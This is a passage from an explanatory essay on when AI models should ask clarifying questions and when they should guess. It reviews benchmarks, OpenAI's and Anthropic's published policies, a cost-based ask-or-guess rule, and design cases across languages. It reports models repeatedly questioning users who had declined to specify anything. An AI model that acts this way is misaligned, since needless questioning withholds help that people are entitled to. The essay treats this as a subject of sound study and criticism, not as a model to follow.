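|---|---|---|---|
| Precise: gives the place, dates, budget and interests | Answer | 66% | 37–97% |
| Vague: "Somewhere in Japan in early spring" | Ask again | 77% | 37–96% |
| Off the point: asks whether Japan is safe | Ask again | 84% | 60–96% |
| Contradictory: wants a cheap trip, then a fancy one | Ask again | 79% | 42–97% |
| Mistaken: wants to see the Eiffel Tower in Kyoto | Ask again | 73% | 39–94% |
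| Refuses: "Anything is fine" | Answer | 44% | 15–73% |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that models answer too soon, as they did with about a quarter of the opening requests, when they should have asked a question first. But after the user had replied, most models asked too much. They questioned users who had already been precise and, even more often, users who did not want to specify anything. Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to question 85 per cent of the users who refused to specify.

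This is a particular problem for people who habitually reply "whatever is easiest". In the benchmark, such a reply counts as permission to guess, but many models respond by asking again. None of the imaginary users has a stated culture, so the results do not show who would have this problem most often.

#### Do models get worse as a dialogue continues?

Luo and colleagues also report that models' average accuracy fell as a dialogue went on, from 77 per cent on the first turn to 54 per cent on the second and 49 per cent on the third. But the way they calculated accuracy may explain much of this fall. Each model's second-turn figure is almost exactly its first-turn accuracy multiplied by its average accuracy across the six kinds of reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 0.534 × 0.712 = 0.380, and the published figure is 38.0 per cent. The second turn therefore seems to count as correct only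 if the first one was too. On that basis, a model that made the right choice 80 per cent of the time on every turn would score 80 per cent, then 64, then 51.

The third turn also covers only the four kinds of user who still need to be asked a question. Three of the ten models scored higher on it than on the second turn, probably because it left out the users they tended to question too much. The benchmark's dialogues have at most three turns, so they provide little evidence about long conversations.

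The researchers also built a system called ClarifyAgent, which keeps a list of missing details and infers which of the six types of user it has. With Llama 3.1 8B, it raised average accuracy from 71.2 to 88.4 per cent. With users who refused to clarify, accuracy rose from 44.4 to 81.7 per cent. The system still asked 42 per cent of the precise users unnecessary questions. It could also do less well with real people, who do not fit neatly into the six types.

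### People often act first and check afterwards

A model's low rate of asking might not be a fault if people also rarely ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compares models with people in 100 English conversations from a building game based on Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see a target structure and described it to the other, the builder, who placed coloured blocks. Linguists had already marked words or phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "that" or "the red end".

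The people in these conversations made 182 requests for clarification and 218 for confirmation, but Madge and colleagues found only one case in which a question came anywhere near an ambiguous reference. People asked instead about details that the architect had left out of the instructions, such as "what color blocks?" or how to orient them.

Many of the ambiguous words caused no problems. If the architect says "that's perfect", it hardly matters whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower. When an instruction was ambiguous, builders usually acted on their best guess and then asked, "like that?" This resembles a restricted offer, except that the builder presents the guess as a finished action.

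The method suits a game in which the architect can watch every move and the builder can easily remove a block, but it sometimes wasted effort. One builder who was told to build "the same thing on the other side" guessed wrong and had to redo a lot of work. A model given the same instruction asked whether to mirror the blocks.

Overall, the models were somewhat more likely than people to ask about ambiguous references. For the 16 references to objects in the game, people asked no relevant questions, while the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, asked five. One person judged which questions were relevant. The models' instructions required them to include a question if anything was unclear, so the result does not show that they would have asked without that instruction. None of the models acted first and then asked "like that?", as the builders did.

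Madge and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps models ask questions. Llama 2, an older model, asked 276 questions in total, which rose to 303 when it was told to think step by step and 327 when it was given a worked example. Llama 3.3 asked the most, 383, but it was also by far the largest model in the comparison, so size may matter as much as reasoning.

#### When a correction is as easy as an answer

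*ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why guessing can work well in a chat. In its example, a user asks about the source of the Nile, which could mean the river or a board game called *Source of the Nile*, and ChatGPT describes the river. A user who meant the game can say so in one more message, which is no more work than answering a clarifying question, and everyone who meant the river gets an answer sooner.

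In the ask-or-guess rule, this means that the loss from a wrong guess, *L*, is no greater than the burden of a question, *c*. Asking is then never worthwhile, because it requires *c* to be less than *a*(1 − *p*)*L*, and *a*(1 − *p*) cannot be more than 1. But the argument works only if the user notices the mistake. A user who wanted a board game will notice that a description of Lake Victoria is wrong, but one who gets another country's tax deadline may not realise it.

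### Evidence from Chinese

Gan and colleagues also built a benchmark of 310 tasks in English and Chinese, in which a model that guesses missing details fails even if the guess is right. In one task, a customer orders a pizza without giving the type or size, and the model has to find out both. Another language model plays the customer, following a script based on a human conversation.

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 50.8 per cent of the tasks and Llama 3.1 405B about 60 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for people. Both models are from 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The scores also understate how often the models filled individual gaps, because most tasks contain three to five gaps and missing one means failing the task. A model with an independent 85 per cent chance of filling each of four gaps would complete only 52 per cent of the tasks.

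The parallel versions would let researchers compare how models handle the same task in English and Chinese, though the match is not exact because the team wrote the tasks in Chinese, translated them with GPT-4 and then adapted them to Western expectations. A difference in success would also be hard to interpret, because a model can fail by not asking, by asking about the wrong thing or by misunderstanding the reply.

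#### Can models recognise ambiguity in Chinese?

In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier step, whether models detect that a Chinese sentence has two meanings. One example is *bǎohù zhǔrén de māo*, word for word "protect owner *de* cat". It means "protect the owner's cat" if the particle *de* links only "owner" to "cat", and "the cat that protects its owner" if *de* links the whole phrase "protect owner" to "cat".

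Their collection has 5,712 short sentences and phrases, of which 2,414 are ambiguous. They tested 12 open models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. Asked to say yes or no, without reasoning, to whether each item was ambiguous, the models were right between 43 and 63 per cent of the time. Calling every item unambiguous would have scored 58 per cent, and ten of the 12 models did worse than that. Shown an ambiguous sentence next to a similar clear one, the models picked the ambiguous one between 51 and 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

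Reasoning step by step helped in most cases, though the task remained difficult. Mo and colleagues describe three common mistakes in the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B. One was to identify only one meaning. Another was to identify both but reject one as less natural and label the phrase clear. The model did this with a phrase that can mean either "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery".

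The third mistake was to treat missing information as ambiguity. Given a sentence meaning roughly "the one liked is Xiaoming", the model called it ambiguous because it did not say who liked Xiaoming. The researchers counted this as an error because they were looking for two grammatical structures. But an assistant may need to ask about a missing subject, especially in a language like Mandarin, whose speakers often leave the subject out.

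The collection is not perfectly reliable. A language model first sorted the sentences, and the two annotators then reviewed the ones it had called ambiguous. The sentences marked unambiguous received less human checking, so some of the models' supposed false alarms may have been correct.

#### Two confident translations

Mo and colleagues also looked for doubt in what the models did. They had each model translate a sentence into English 50 times and grouped the translations by meaning. If a proportion *p*₁ had the first meaning, *p*₂ the second, and so on, the amount of disagreement is

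−(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …).

This measure, called *semantic entropy*, is 0 if all the translations mean the same thing and about 0.69 if they are split evenly between two meanings. The table shows the results for the sentence about the cat, leaving out other and poor translations.

| Model | "The cat that protects its owner": base / tuned | "Protect the owner's cat": base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
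| Qwen3-8B | 36% / 100% | 46% / 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% / 0% | 86% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% / 100% | 42% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4% / 0% | 86% / 100% |

After instruction tuning, each model gave the same meaning all 50 times, but the models differed on which meaning they gave. A user who checked a translation by asking the same assistant again would get the same answer and might well trust it, even though a different assistant would give the opposite meaning just as consistently.

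The pattern was weaker across all the sentences. Before tuning, the average entropy for Qwen2.5-7B was 1.61 for ambiguous sentences and 1.31 for similar clear ones. After tuning, the averages were 0.44 and 0.38. Tuning made the translations much more uniform and reduced the difference between ambiguous and clear sentences. But most of the variety in the base model was unrelated to ambiguity, since it also appeared with clear sentences. Much of it may have been ordinary inconsistency, which users would not miss.

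These are fairly small open models, and the sentences came without the context that would often show which meaning the speaker intended. The researchers did not test English sentences for comparison or give the models a chance to ask. The results therefore don't show that models handle ambiguity worse in Chinese than in English, or that they ask about it less.

### The same request in different languages

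Three findings all come from conversations in English: models rarely ask unless prompted, they keep questioning users who refuse to clarify, and people act first and check afterwards. CAPRI's main results also come from conversations in English. LocQA uses the same questions in 12 languages but does not count the replies that ask for the user's country. No published study appears to report how often a model asks for clarification of the same request in different languages, although one may exist.

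Models may handle unclear requests differently in different languages. Some models followed Persian etiquette much better when TaarofBench was translated into Persian, so the language of a conversation can change how a model behaves. Models might learn when to ask for clarification from the text in each language, or they might learn it mainly from training in English and apply the same habits everywhere.

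Researchers could start by running LocQA again and counting how often models ask for clarification, but they should not expect the ideal rate to be the same in every language. A question in Japanese about the tax year almost certainly concerns Japan, while one in Spanish could concern any of 20 countries. Suppose the best guess has a 98 per cent chance of being right in Japanese and a 30 per cent chance in Spanish, a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, and nine users in ten give a usable answer when asked. Asking is then worthwhile in Japanese only if it is less trouble than losing about 11 seconds, but in Spanish it is worthwhile even if it is as much trouble as losing six minutes.

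To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need a request that omits the same information in every language. The message about booking a table for a brother's guests would work fairly well, because it leaves out the number of diners and the time in English, Japanese and Mandarin alike. Researchers would also need many such requests if models ask as rarely as Su and Cardie found. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between a rate of 0.5 per cent in one language and 1 per cent in another, they would need roughly 4,700 requests in each. Telling the models that they may ask questions would make the test easier, because they would ask more often, but the test would no longer measure what they do without that permission.

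## Whether one clarification policy can serve every deployment

Language models seldom ask for clarification unless their instructions encourage it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published at least some of the instructions they give their models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, which is close to the ask-or-guess rule. A model should first look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. If it is still unsure, it should attempt the task anyway and mention what would help it do better, unless the task is too unclear to attempt or a mistake would be too serious.

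When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list the ones in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. OpenAI counts it as a mistake to ask first whether the user means New York or Minnesota. But when a user wants help writing a Valentine's Day card to their husband, the model should ask what tone they want and whether there are special memories to include, because a generic card would hardly help.

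The ask-or-guess rule can explain why an assistant might guess which Rochester a user means but ask for details before writing a card. Most people who type "Rochester" probably mean the city in New York, and a wrong guess delays the others by only a few seconds. A card with nothing personal in it will almost certainly need rewriting. Still, guessing New York always delays the same people, such as those who live in the English town of Rochester.

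In its apps, Anthropic gives its model Claude standing instructions called a *system prompt*. The September 2026 version, *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트*, says Claude "tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification". An earlier prompt also told Claude to avoid asking more than one question per response. In *Claude's Constitution*, a longer document that Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they list unnecessary questions during simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying.

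The two companies may disagree about the Valentine's card, since Anthropic's prompt seems to favour writing a draft before asking anything. Neither approach is obviously wrong, because some people find it easier to describe what they want and others to criticise a draft.

Both policies may have changed since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but the announced changes mainly concern teenagers, false premises and openness about what a model can do. Anthropic can change its prompt when it releases a new model.

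#### Room for local differences

Neither company appears to have published a clarification policy that changes with the user's language or culture, though OpenAI's Model Spec allows one. It gives each instruction a level of authority, and in OpenAI's own consumer products localization can normally override only the lowest level, called *guidelines*. The instruction about clarifying questions is a guideline, while the instructions to stay within an agreed scope and to minimise irreversible side effects are at the highest level. A version of ChatGPT for one country could therefore ask fewer everyday questions, but it could not be less careful about deleting files.

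OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI says localization may affect language or tone, but not the substance of the facts. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports plans for a United Arab Emirates version that OpenAI would offer alongside the global one. A company that already makes national versions could easily make them differ in when they ask for clarification.

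Anthropic's Korean documentation gives the Fable 5.1 prompt in English, which suggests that people who write in Korean get the same instructions as everyone else. But the programmer Simon Willison points out that Anthropic has not published important parts of Claude's prompt, and these could include instructions about language.

### One rule, different behaviour

Using one rule everywhere is much easier to defend than using one pattern of behaviour. Another of OpenAI's examples is the question "Who's on the roster of the giants?" The Giants could be a baseball team in San Francisco, an American football team in New York or a baseball team in Tokyo, so the model should ask which one the user means or cover all three. If it remembers that the user supports San Francisco, it should list that team's players without asking. If the user writes in Japanese, the Tokyo team is by far the most likely.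 An assistant that follows one rule should therefore ask some of these users and not others.

Even two people who write in English may need opposite treatment. OpenAI also describes a developer who wants a model to translate some code into JavaScript and output only code. The model should guess where the code will run rather than ask, and can note its assumption in a code comment. The output may go straight into the developer's software, which cannot answer a question, and in that case *a*, the chance of a usable answer, is zero.

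The ask-or-guess rule, *c* < *a*(1 − *p*)*L*, shows how far behaviour can vary. It can also be written as

*p* < 1 − *c*/(*aL*).

The right-hand side is a threshold. The assistant should ask when its confidence in its best guess, *p*, is below it.

Several hypothetical booking assistants receive the same mix of unclear requests. A wrong guess always wastes ten minutes, and an assistant's confidence in its best guess is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 100 per cent. Compared with the first deployment in the table, the second differs only in how much a question bothers people, and the third differs only in how often people's answers are usable.

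| Deployment | *c* | *a* | Ask if confidence is below | Share of unclear requests that lead to a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.9 | 89% | 78% |
| Questions bother people more | 3 | 0.9 | 67% | 33% |
| Usable answers are rarer | 1 | 0.4 | 75% | 50% |

All three assistants follow the same rule correctly, but one asks more than twice as often as another. A researcher who counted only their questions might conclude that they follow different policies.

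By these numbers, a threshold for asking that works well in one deployment can be worse than never asking in another. Where questions bother people more, users lose an average of 2.25 minutes per request to mistakes and annoyance under the best threshold (67 per cent). They would lose 2.69 minutes under the threshold from the starting point (89 per cent), and 2.5 minutes if the assistant never asked anything.

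Copying the threshold in the opposite direction does less harm relative to never asking. Users at the starting point would lose 1.58 minutes per request with the lower threshold, compared with 1.14 with the right one and 2.5 with no clarifying questions. The inputs are invented, and a different mix of requests would change the results.

#### When a mistake is serious

If a wrong guess wastes 1,000 minutes, or roughly two working days, the thresholds for the three deployments rise to 99.9, 99.7 and 99.8 per cent. All three assistants then ask about more than 99 per cent of unclear requests, so the differences between them almost disappear. Even if a question were as unwelcome as losing half an hour, the assistant should ask whenever it was less than about 97 per cent sure of its guess.

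A serious risk can therefore outweigh courtesy without a special exception to the rule. But asking may not remove the risk. Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure and only 40 per cent of the answers it gets are usable. Guessing wastes 100 minutes on average, while asking wastes 61. Asking is clearly worthwhile, but most of the risk remains, so the assistant should look for a more reliable way to check or a safer way to act.

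### The argument for a single rule

The case for using one rule everywhere could go like this:

1. People everywhere clear up misunderstandings in much the same way.
2. Anyone who receives an unclear request has to balance the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of a question.
3. If the balance involves the same things everywhere, an assistant can use the same rule to strike it.

The twelve-language study of repair supports premise 1, at least for friends and relatives talking face to face. Designers therefore have reason to expect that users in any language will understand a question like "Which Friday?", though the study does not show that users will welcome it from an assistant. The argument may not need this premise. If speakers of some language cleared up misunderstandings in a completely different way, an assistant could still weigh the burden of doing it their way against the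 risk of guessing.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, partly because it leaves so much open. *c* can include wasted time, embarrassment, an insult to a senior or the pleasure of getting attention. A rule that allows for all of these will fit any community, but only because someone still has to find out how large each one is. Sachiko Ide's account of Japanese politeness suggests a different objection, that people often follow the norms of their role without weighing anything. This is a good reason to doubt that the rule describes how people decide, but it is less of a problem for designers, who can count a breach of a norm as part of *c*.

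The conclusion is therefore plausible but modest. It gives no support to a uniform habit such as always attempting an answer first.

A separate, practical argument for uniform behaviour is that people can predict it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that published defaults help people anticipate what a model will do and tell whether an odd response is a bug. If an assistant asked one person to clarify a booking but silently guessed for another, neither would know whether it had malfunctioned or had judged them by their names.

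Askell and Carlsmith see similar advantages in clear rules, such as making violations easier to identify. But they generally prefer to give Claude good judgement, because rule-writers cannot foresee every situation. They would use firm rules mainly where mistakes are severe, where judgement may be unreliable, or where people could manipulate a model that lacked firm commitments. On that basis, "never delete a user's only copy without confirmation" is a good candidate for a universal rule, but "never ask more than one question" is not.

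### The argument for local policies

Someone who favours different policies in different places would add some claims about people and about training:

1. Questions bother people more in some communities than in others.
2. In some communities, a question is less likely to bring a reliable answer.
3. Assistants learned when to ask mainly from the preferences of English speakers.
4. A default that suits English speakers may therefore be wrong elsewhere.

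There is good evidence for premise 1 in conversations between people. For example, Vietnamese speakers consider "Huh?" rude when a junior says it to a senior. But an assistant has no age or rank, and nobody seems to have measured how much the same assistant's questions bother people in different countries. Even if the premise holds for assistants, they may not need to ask less often, because asking more politely might solve the problem.

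The evidence for premise 2 includes gratuitous concurrence, where people say yes without agreeing, but whether they do so depends heavily on who is asking. People who would agree with anything a police officer suggested may have no trouble telling a booking assistant that its guess is wrong. To estimate *a* realistically, a designer will have to count the usable answers in the deployment itself.

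Premise 3 is the hardest to check. Su and Cardie suggested that raters prefer direct answers, but they did not test this or compare raters who spoke different languages. OpenAI instructs its models to assume that users have goals and preferences "similar to an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. If a model learned what is average mainly from English text and English-speaking raters, which questions it treats as trivial might reflect English speakers' habits.

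#### Claude in 20 languages

The evidence on Claude does not fit very well with a simple version of premise 3, in which a model carries English-speaking habits unchanged into every language. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026, compares 309,815 conversations in the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai. The researchers used Claude to label which of 339 values, such as warmth or accuracy, it had expressed in each conversation. They then placed the conversations on four scales, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed.

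Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and emphasized accuracy and precision more in English and Russian. It was most accommodating in Arabic and most cautious in English. Two people who asked for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore form different opinions of how good the plan was. Anthropic did not choose these differences, does not yet know what caused them, and has no specification for how Claude's values should vary between languages.

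So a company can give Claude the same instructions everywhere and still get different behaviour. The researchers did not count clarifying questions, so their results don't show whether Claude asks fewer in Arabic than in English. A more accommodating assistant might accept a vague request without comment, or ask more about what the user would like. The four scales also capture only 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's values. Because Claude did the labelling, some of the differences could reflect how it interprets polite phrases in each language.

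The findings strengthen the case for testing each language separately, but they don't support any particular local setting. Anthropic suggests that the right variation depends on what speakers of each language want. Asking them is safer than relying on a list of high-context countries, which could lead a designer to change *c* in the wrong direction.

A mistaken setting would also affect many people. If one hotel clerk wrongly believes that Japanese guests dislike questions, only guests at that hotel are affected. If a company builds the same belief into an assistant, every Japanese user may get a guess when they wanted a question. Askell and Carlsmith give a similar reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement. Its mistakes can repeat across many conversations and be harder to correct than one person's.

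### The argument for adapting to each user

People in the same country differ far more than the averages of most countries do, at least in surveys of values. An assistant that adapts to the individual can avoid treating a talkative Finn as reserved or an impatient Brazilian as sociable. It also has less need to infer people's manners from their names. A French name and phone number are good evidence that a customer wants a temperature in Celsius, but poor evidence of how many questions they will tolerate.

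Settings by language are especially hard to get right for people who use more than one language. A Vietnamese engineer might write to an assistant in English at work and in Vietnamese at home. With one setting per language, the assistant might question the engineer freely about a spreadsheet but guess the details of a family holiday. This could be a mistake if the engineer is equally patient with questions in both languages. It could also be right by accident, because people may expect different things in each language or be in less of a hurry at home.

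OpenAI's rules would already allow this kind of adaptation, because they let users change a guideline implicitly, through tone or earlier messages that show what they prefer. A user who says outright "Just pick something and tell me what you picked" gives the assistant better evidence of their preference than a survey could.

The main difficulty is that a new user has provided no evidence, so an assistant has to start with some estimate. A local average is a reasonable choice if somebody has measured it. Suppose an assistant begins by assuming that 90 per cent of answers are usable, and gives this as much weight as ten real answers. If a user's first three answers are all unusable, the estimate falls to 9/13, or about 69 per cent. After ten unusable answers it is 9/20, or 45 per cent. In the booking example, the confidence threshold would fall only from 89 to 86 per cent after three bad answers,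 and to 78 per cent after ten, by which time most people would have lost patience.

An assistant can also draw the wrong conclusion from a user's behavior. Someone who ignores a question may dislike questions, or may have been interrupted. If the assistant responds by asking less, it gets fewer chances to find out that it was wrong. It could still ask occasionally, when the answer would help most, or let the user choose how often it asks. If the user doesn't want it to keep a record of their habits, it can only fall back on the local average or a general default.

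### Five designs and four hard cases

The table compares five options between identical behaviour for everyone and a separate policy for each person. The fixed design always attempts an answer before asking because both companies tend to favour that approach, though their actual policies are more flexible.

| Design | Japanese customer-service line | English speaker in Lagos | Medicine dose | Agent about to delete files |
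|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: always try first | Could change the wrong booking | May give an American answer | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Settings by language | May ask too little | Treats Lagos like Chicago | Could weaken a necessary check | Little help |
| Settings by the business | Works well | Works well if the business is local | Works well with medical advice | Works well for company files |
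| Learning from the user | Little to learn from one call | Works well after a few messages | Could learn to skip a necessary check | Could learn to skip a necessary check |
| Answering with a stated assumption | Slow over the phone | Works well | Not safe enough | Too late, unless the user can undo it |

#### A Japanese customer-service line

A caller to a hotel's booking line says *Yoyaku o henkō shitai n desu ga*, literally "I would like to change my booking, but". The caller politely leaves the sentence unfinished for the hotel to take over, and gives no name, date or booking number. Customers expect hotel staff to ask for these details, and a guess could change a stranger's reservation. A designer who had heard that Japanese speakers expect others to "read the air" might tell the assistant to ask less in Japanese, but that rule would not suit this call.

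The hotel already knows this, as well as which details its booking system needs, how its staff phrase the questions and how often callers can answer them. The hotel might let the assistant find the booking from the caller's phone number, so that only the new date is missing. A list of assumptions would work less well over the phone than on a screen, because the caller has to listen to all of them to find the wrong one.

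A business can still choose the wrong policy. It may care more about short calls than its customers do, and set the assistant to guess in cases where they would rather be asked. It should check how many bookings customers later had to correct, as well as how long the calls lasted.

#### An English speaker in Lagos

A user in Lagos opens a chat with "How far?", a common Nigerian greeting that means roughly "How are things?" An assistant with one setting for all English speakers might mistake the greeting for an incomplete question and reply, "How far is what?" The user then asks, "When is my tax return due?" The assistant may not notice that the question leaves out the country, and may give the American date, as models often did in LocQA.

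The assistant has put *p* too high for the tax question and too low for the greeting. Changing *c* won't fix either mistake, because neither is about how much questions bother Nigerians. The assistant needs to know Nigerian English better and make better use of the clues in the conversation. If the user has already mentioned prices in naira, it should give the Nigerian deadline without asking. A bank in Lagos could also tell its assistant that nearly all its customers live in Nigeria.

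If there are no clues to the user's country, stating an assumption is a good solution. The user may not know that a date given without a country is wrong, but will notice the words "in the United States" and can correct the assistant in one short message. Even an assistant that cannot tell when it is unsure could do this by naming the country whenever it gives a legal deadline.

#### A medicine dose

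A parent asks, "How much paracetamol can I give my daughter?" The answer depends on her age or weight and on the product, because a spoonful of one paracetamol syrup can contain about twice as much of the drug as a spoonful of another.

An assistant should ask for a child's weight before giving a medicine dose, wherever the parent lives. OpenAI similarly says that a model shown a blurry photograph of a pill bottle should ask for the medicine's name rather than guess that it is ibuprofen. Stating the assumed weight, as in "for a child who weighs 20 kilograms", is not enough, since a worried parent may read only the number of spoonfuls. A parent who prefers the assistant to choose restaurants without asking has not agreed to let it guess a child's weight.

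Asking "What does she weigh?" is safer than asking "Does she weigh about 20 kilograms?", because a hurried parent may say yes to the second question without thinking. The assistant could also ask the parent to type the strength printed on the label, which makes them more likely to check the bottle.

#### An agent about to delete files

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to clean up their email by unsubscribing them from newsletters they don't read and deleting promotional messages from the last six months. The request is fairly clear, but the model could easily misjudge which newsletters the user reads, so it should offer to show the list before unsubscribing. It should also offer to archive the promotional messages instead of deleting them.

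Archiving messages instead of deleting them reduces *L*, so the agent may not need to ask as often. Suppose a wrongly deleted message would waste 1,000 minutes, but the user could restore an archived one in five. With *c* = 1 and *a* = 0.9, the confidence threshold for acting without asking falls from 99.9 to 78 per cent. The agent can then archive most obvious advertisements and tell the user where they are. Archiving is often better than improving the question, because it also protects people who give careless answers.

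OpenAI also wants a model and its user to agree in advance on what the model may do. When a user wants to book a business trip to London, the model lists its plans and assumptions in a single message, including non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, and asks whether they are right. This interrupts the user less than separate questions about flights, hotels and taxis would. The user may still approve the list without reading it, so the budget should not come near the end.

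Too many confirmations make this problem worse. OpenAI warns that frequent requests to approve trivial actions could train people to approve everything. False yeses would then become more likely in every country, including those where people normally say no. An assistant may get more reliable answers about important matters if it guesses freely about small ones.

#### Combining the designs

The designs can be combined. A company could require a check before any serious or irreversible action, for all users everywhere. For other requests, it could use the ask-or-guess rule and let each business supply what it knows about its customers and their answers. The assistant could then start from local measurements, where they exist, and adjust to the user.

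Stating assumptions would handle many of the remaining cases, and a model can sometimes do this before it finishes its answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI introduced in March 2026, can show its plan at the start so that users can redirect it while it works. Users who are happy with the plan don't need to reply, which would suit people who dislike being asked questions but are willing to interrupt.

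### Changing the question instead of the threshold

If people in one place dislike a company's clarifying questions, the company does not have to make its assistant guess more. It can change the form of the question. A user who asks an assistant to move an appointment to Friday could get any of these replies:

- **Open request:** "Sorry, could you say a little more?"
- **Restricted request:** "Which Friday?"
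- **Restricted offer:** "This Friday, the 11th?"

The open request is rarely the best choice in writing, because the user won't know what to add. The offer is the easiest to answer, but it is also the easiest to agree to by mistake. In Japanese, an assistant could phrase an offer as *Jūichi-nichi no kin'yōbi de yoroshii deshō ka?*, "Would Friday the 11th be all right?", which would suit a business speaking to a customer.

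The confidence threshold, 1 − *c*/(*aL*), depends on *c* and *a* only through the ratio *c*/*a*, so two communities can need different questions but the same threshold. Suppose that in the first community, "Which Friday?" bothers people as much as losing 1 minute, and 90 per cent of answers are usable. The ratio is 1/0.9, or 1.11. In the second, the same question seems abrupt and bothers people as much as losing 2 minutes, so the ratio is 2.22. But politely offering a date there bothers people only as much as losing 0.8 minutes, and they correct a wrong guess 72 per cent of the time. The ratio for the offer is 0.8/0.72, or 1.11 again. If a mistake wastes 10 minutes, assistants in both communities should check whenever they are less than 89 per cent sure, by asking "Which Friday?" in the first and offering a date in the second.

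Changing how the assistant asks will not always work. If every form of a clarifying question bothers people in some community, or none gets a reliable answer, the assistant there will have to ask less about ordinary requests.

The best form also depends on the stakes. Suppose an assistant in the second community is 80 per cent sure what the user means. For the appointment, where a mistake wastes 10 minutes, guessing has an expected loss of 2 minutes. Counting the mistakes that remain after asking, the loss is 2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.2 minutes for the blunt question and 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.36 for the polite offer. The offer is the best choice, and the blunt question is worse than not asking. If a mistake would waste 1,000 minutes, the loss is 22 minutes for the blunt question and 56.8 for the offer. The assistant should therefore make a tactful suggestion about Friday but ask the same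 user directly which files to delete.
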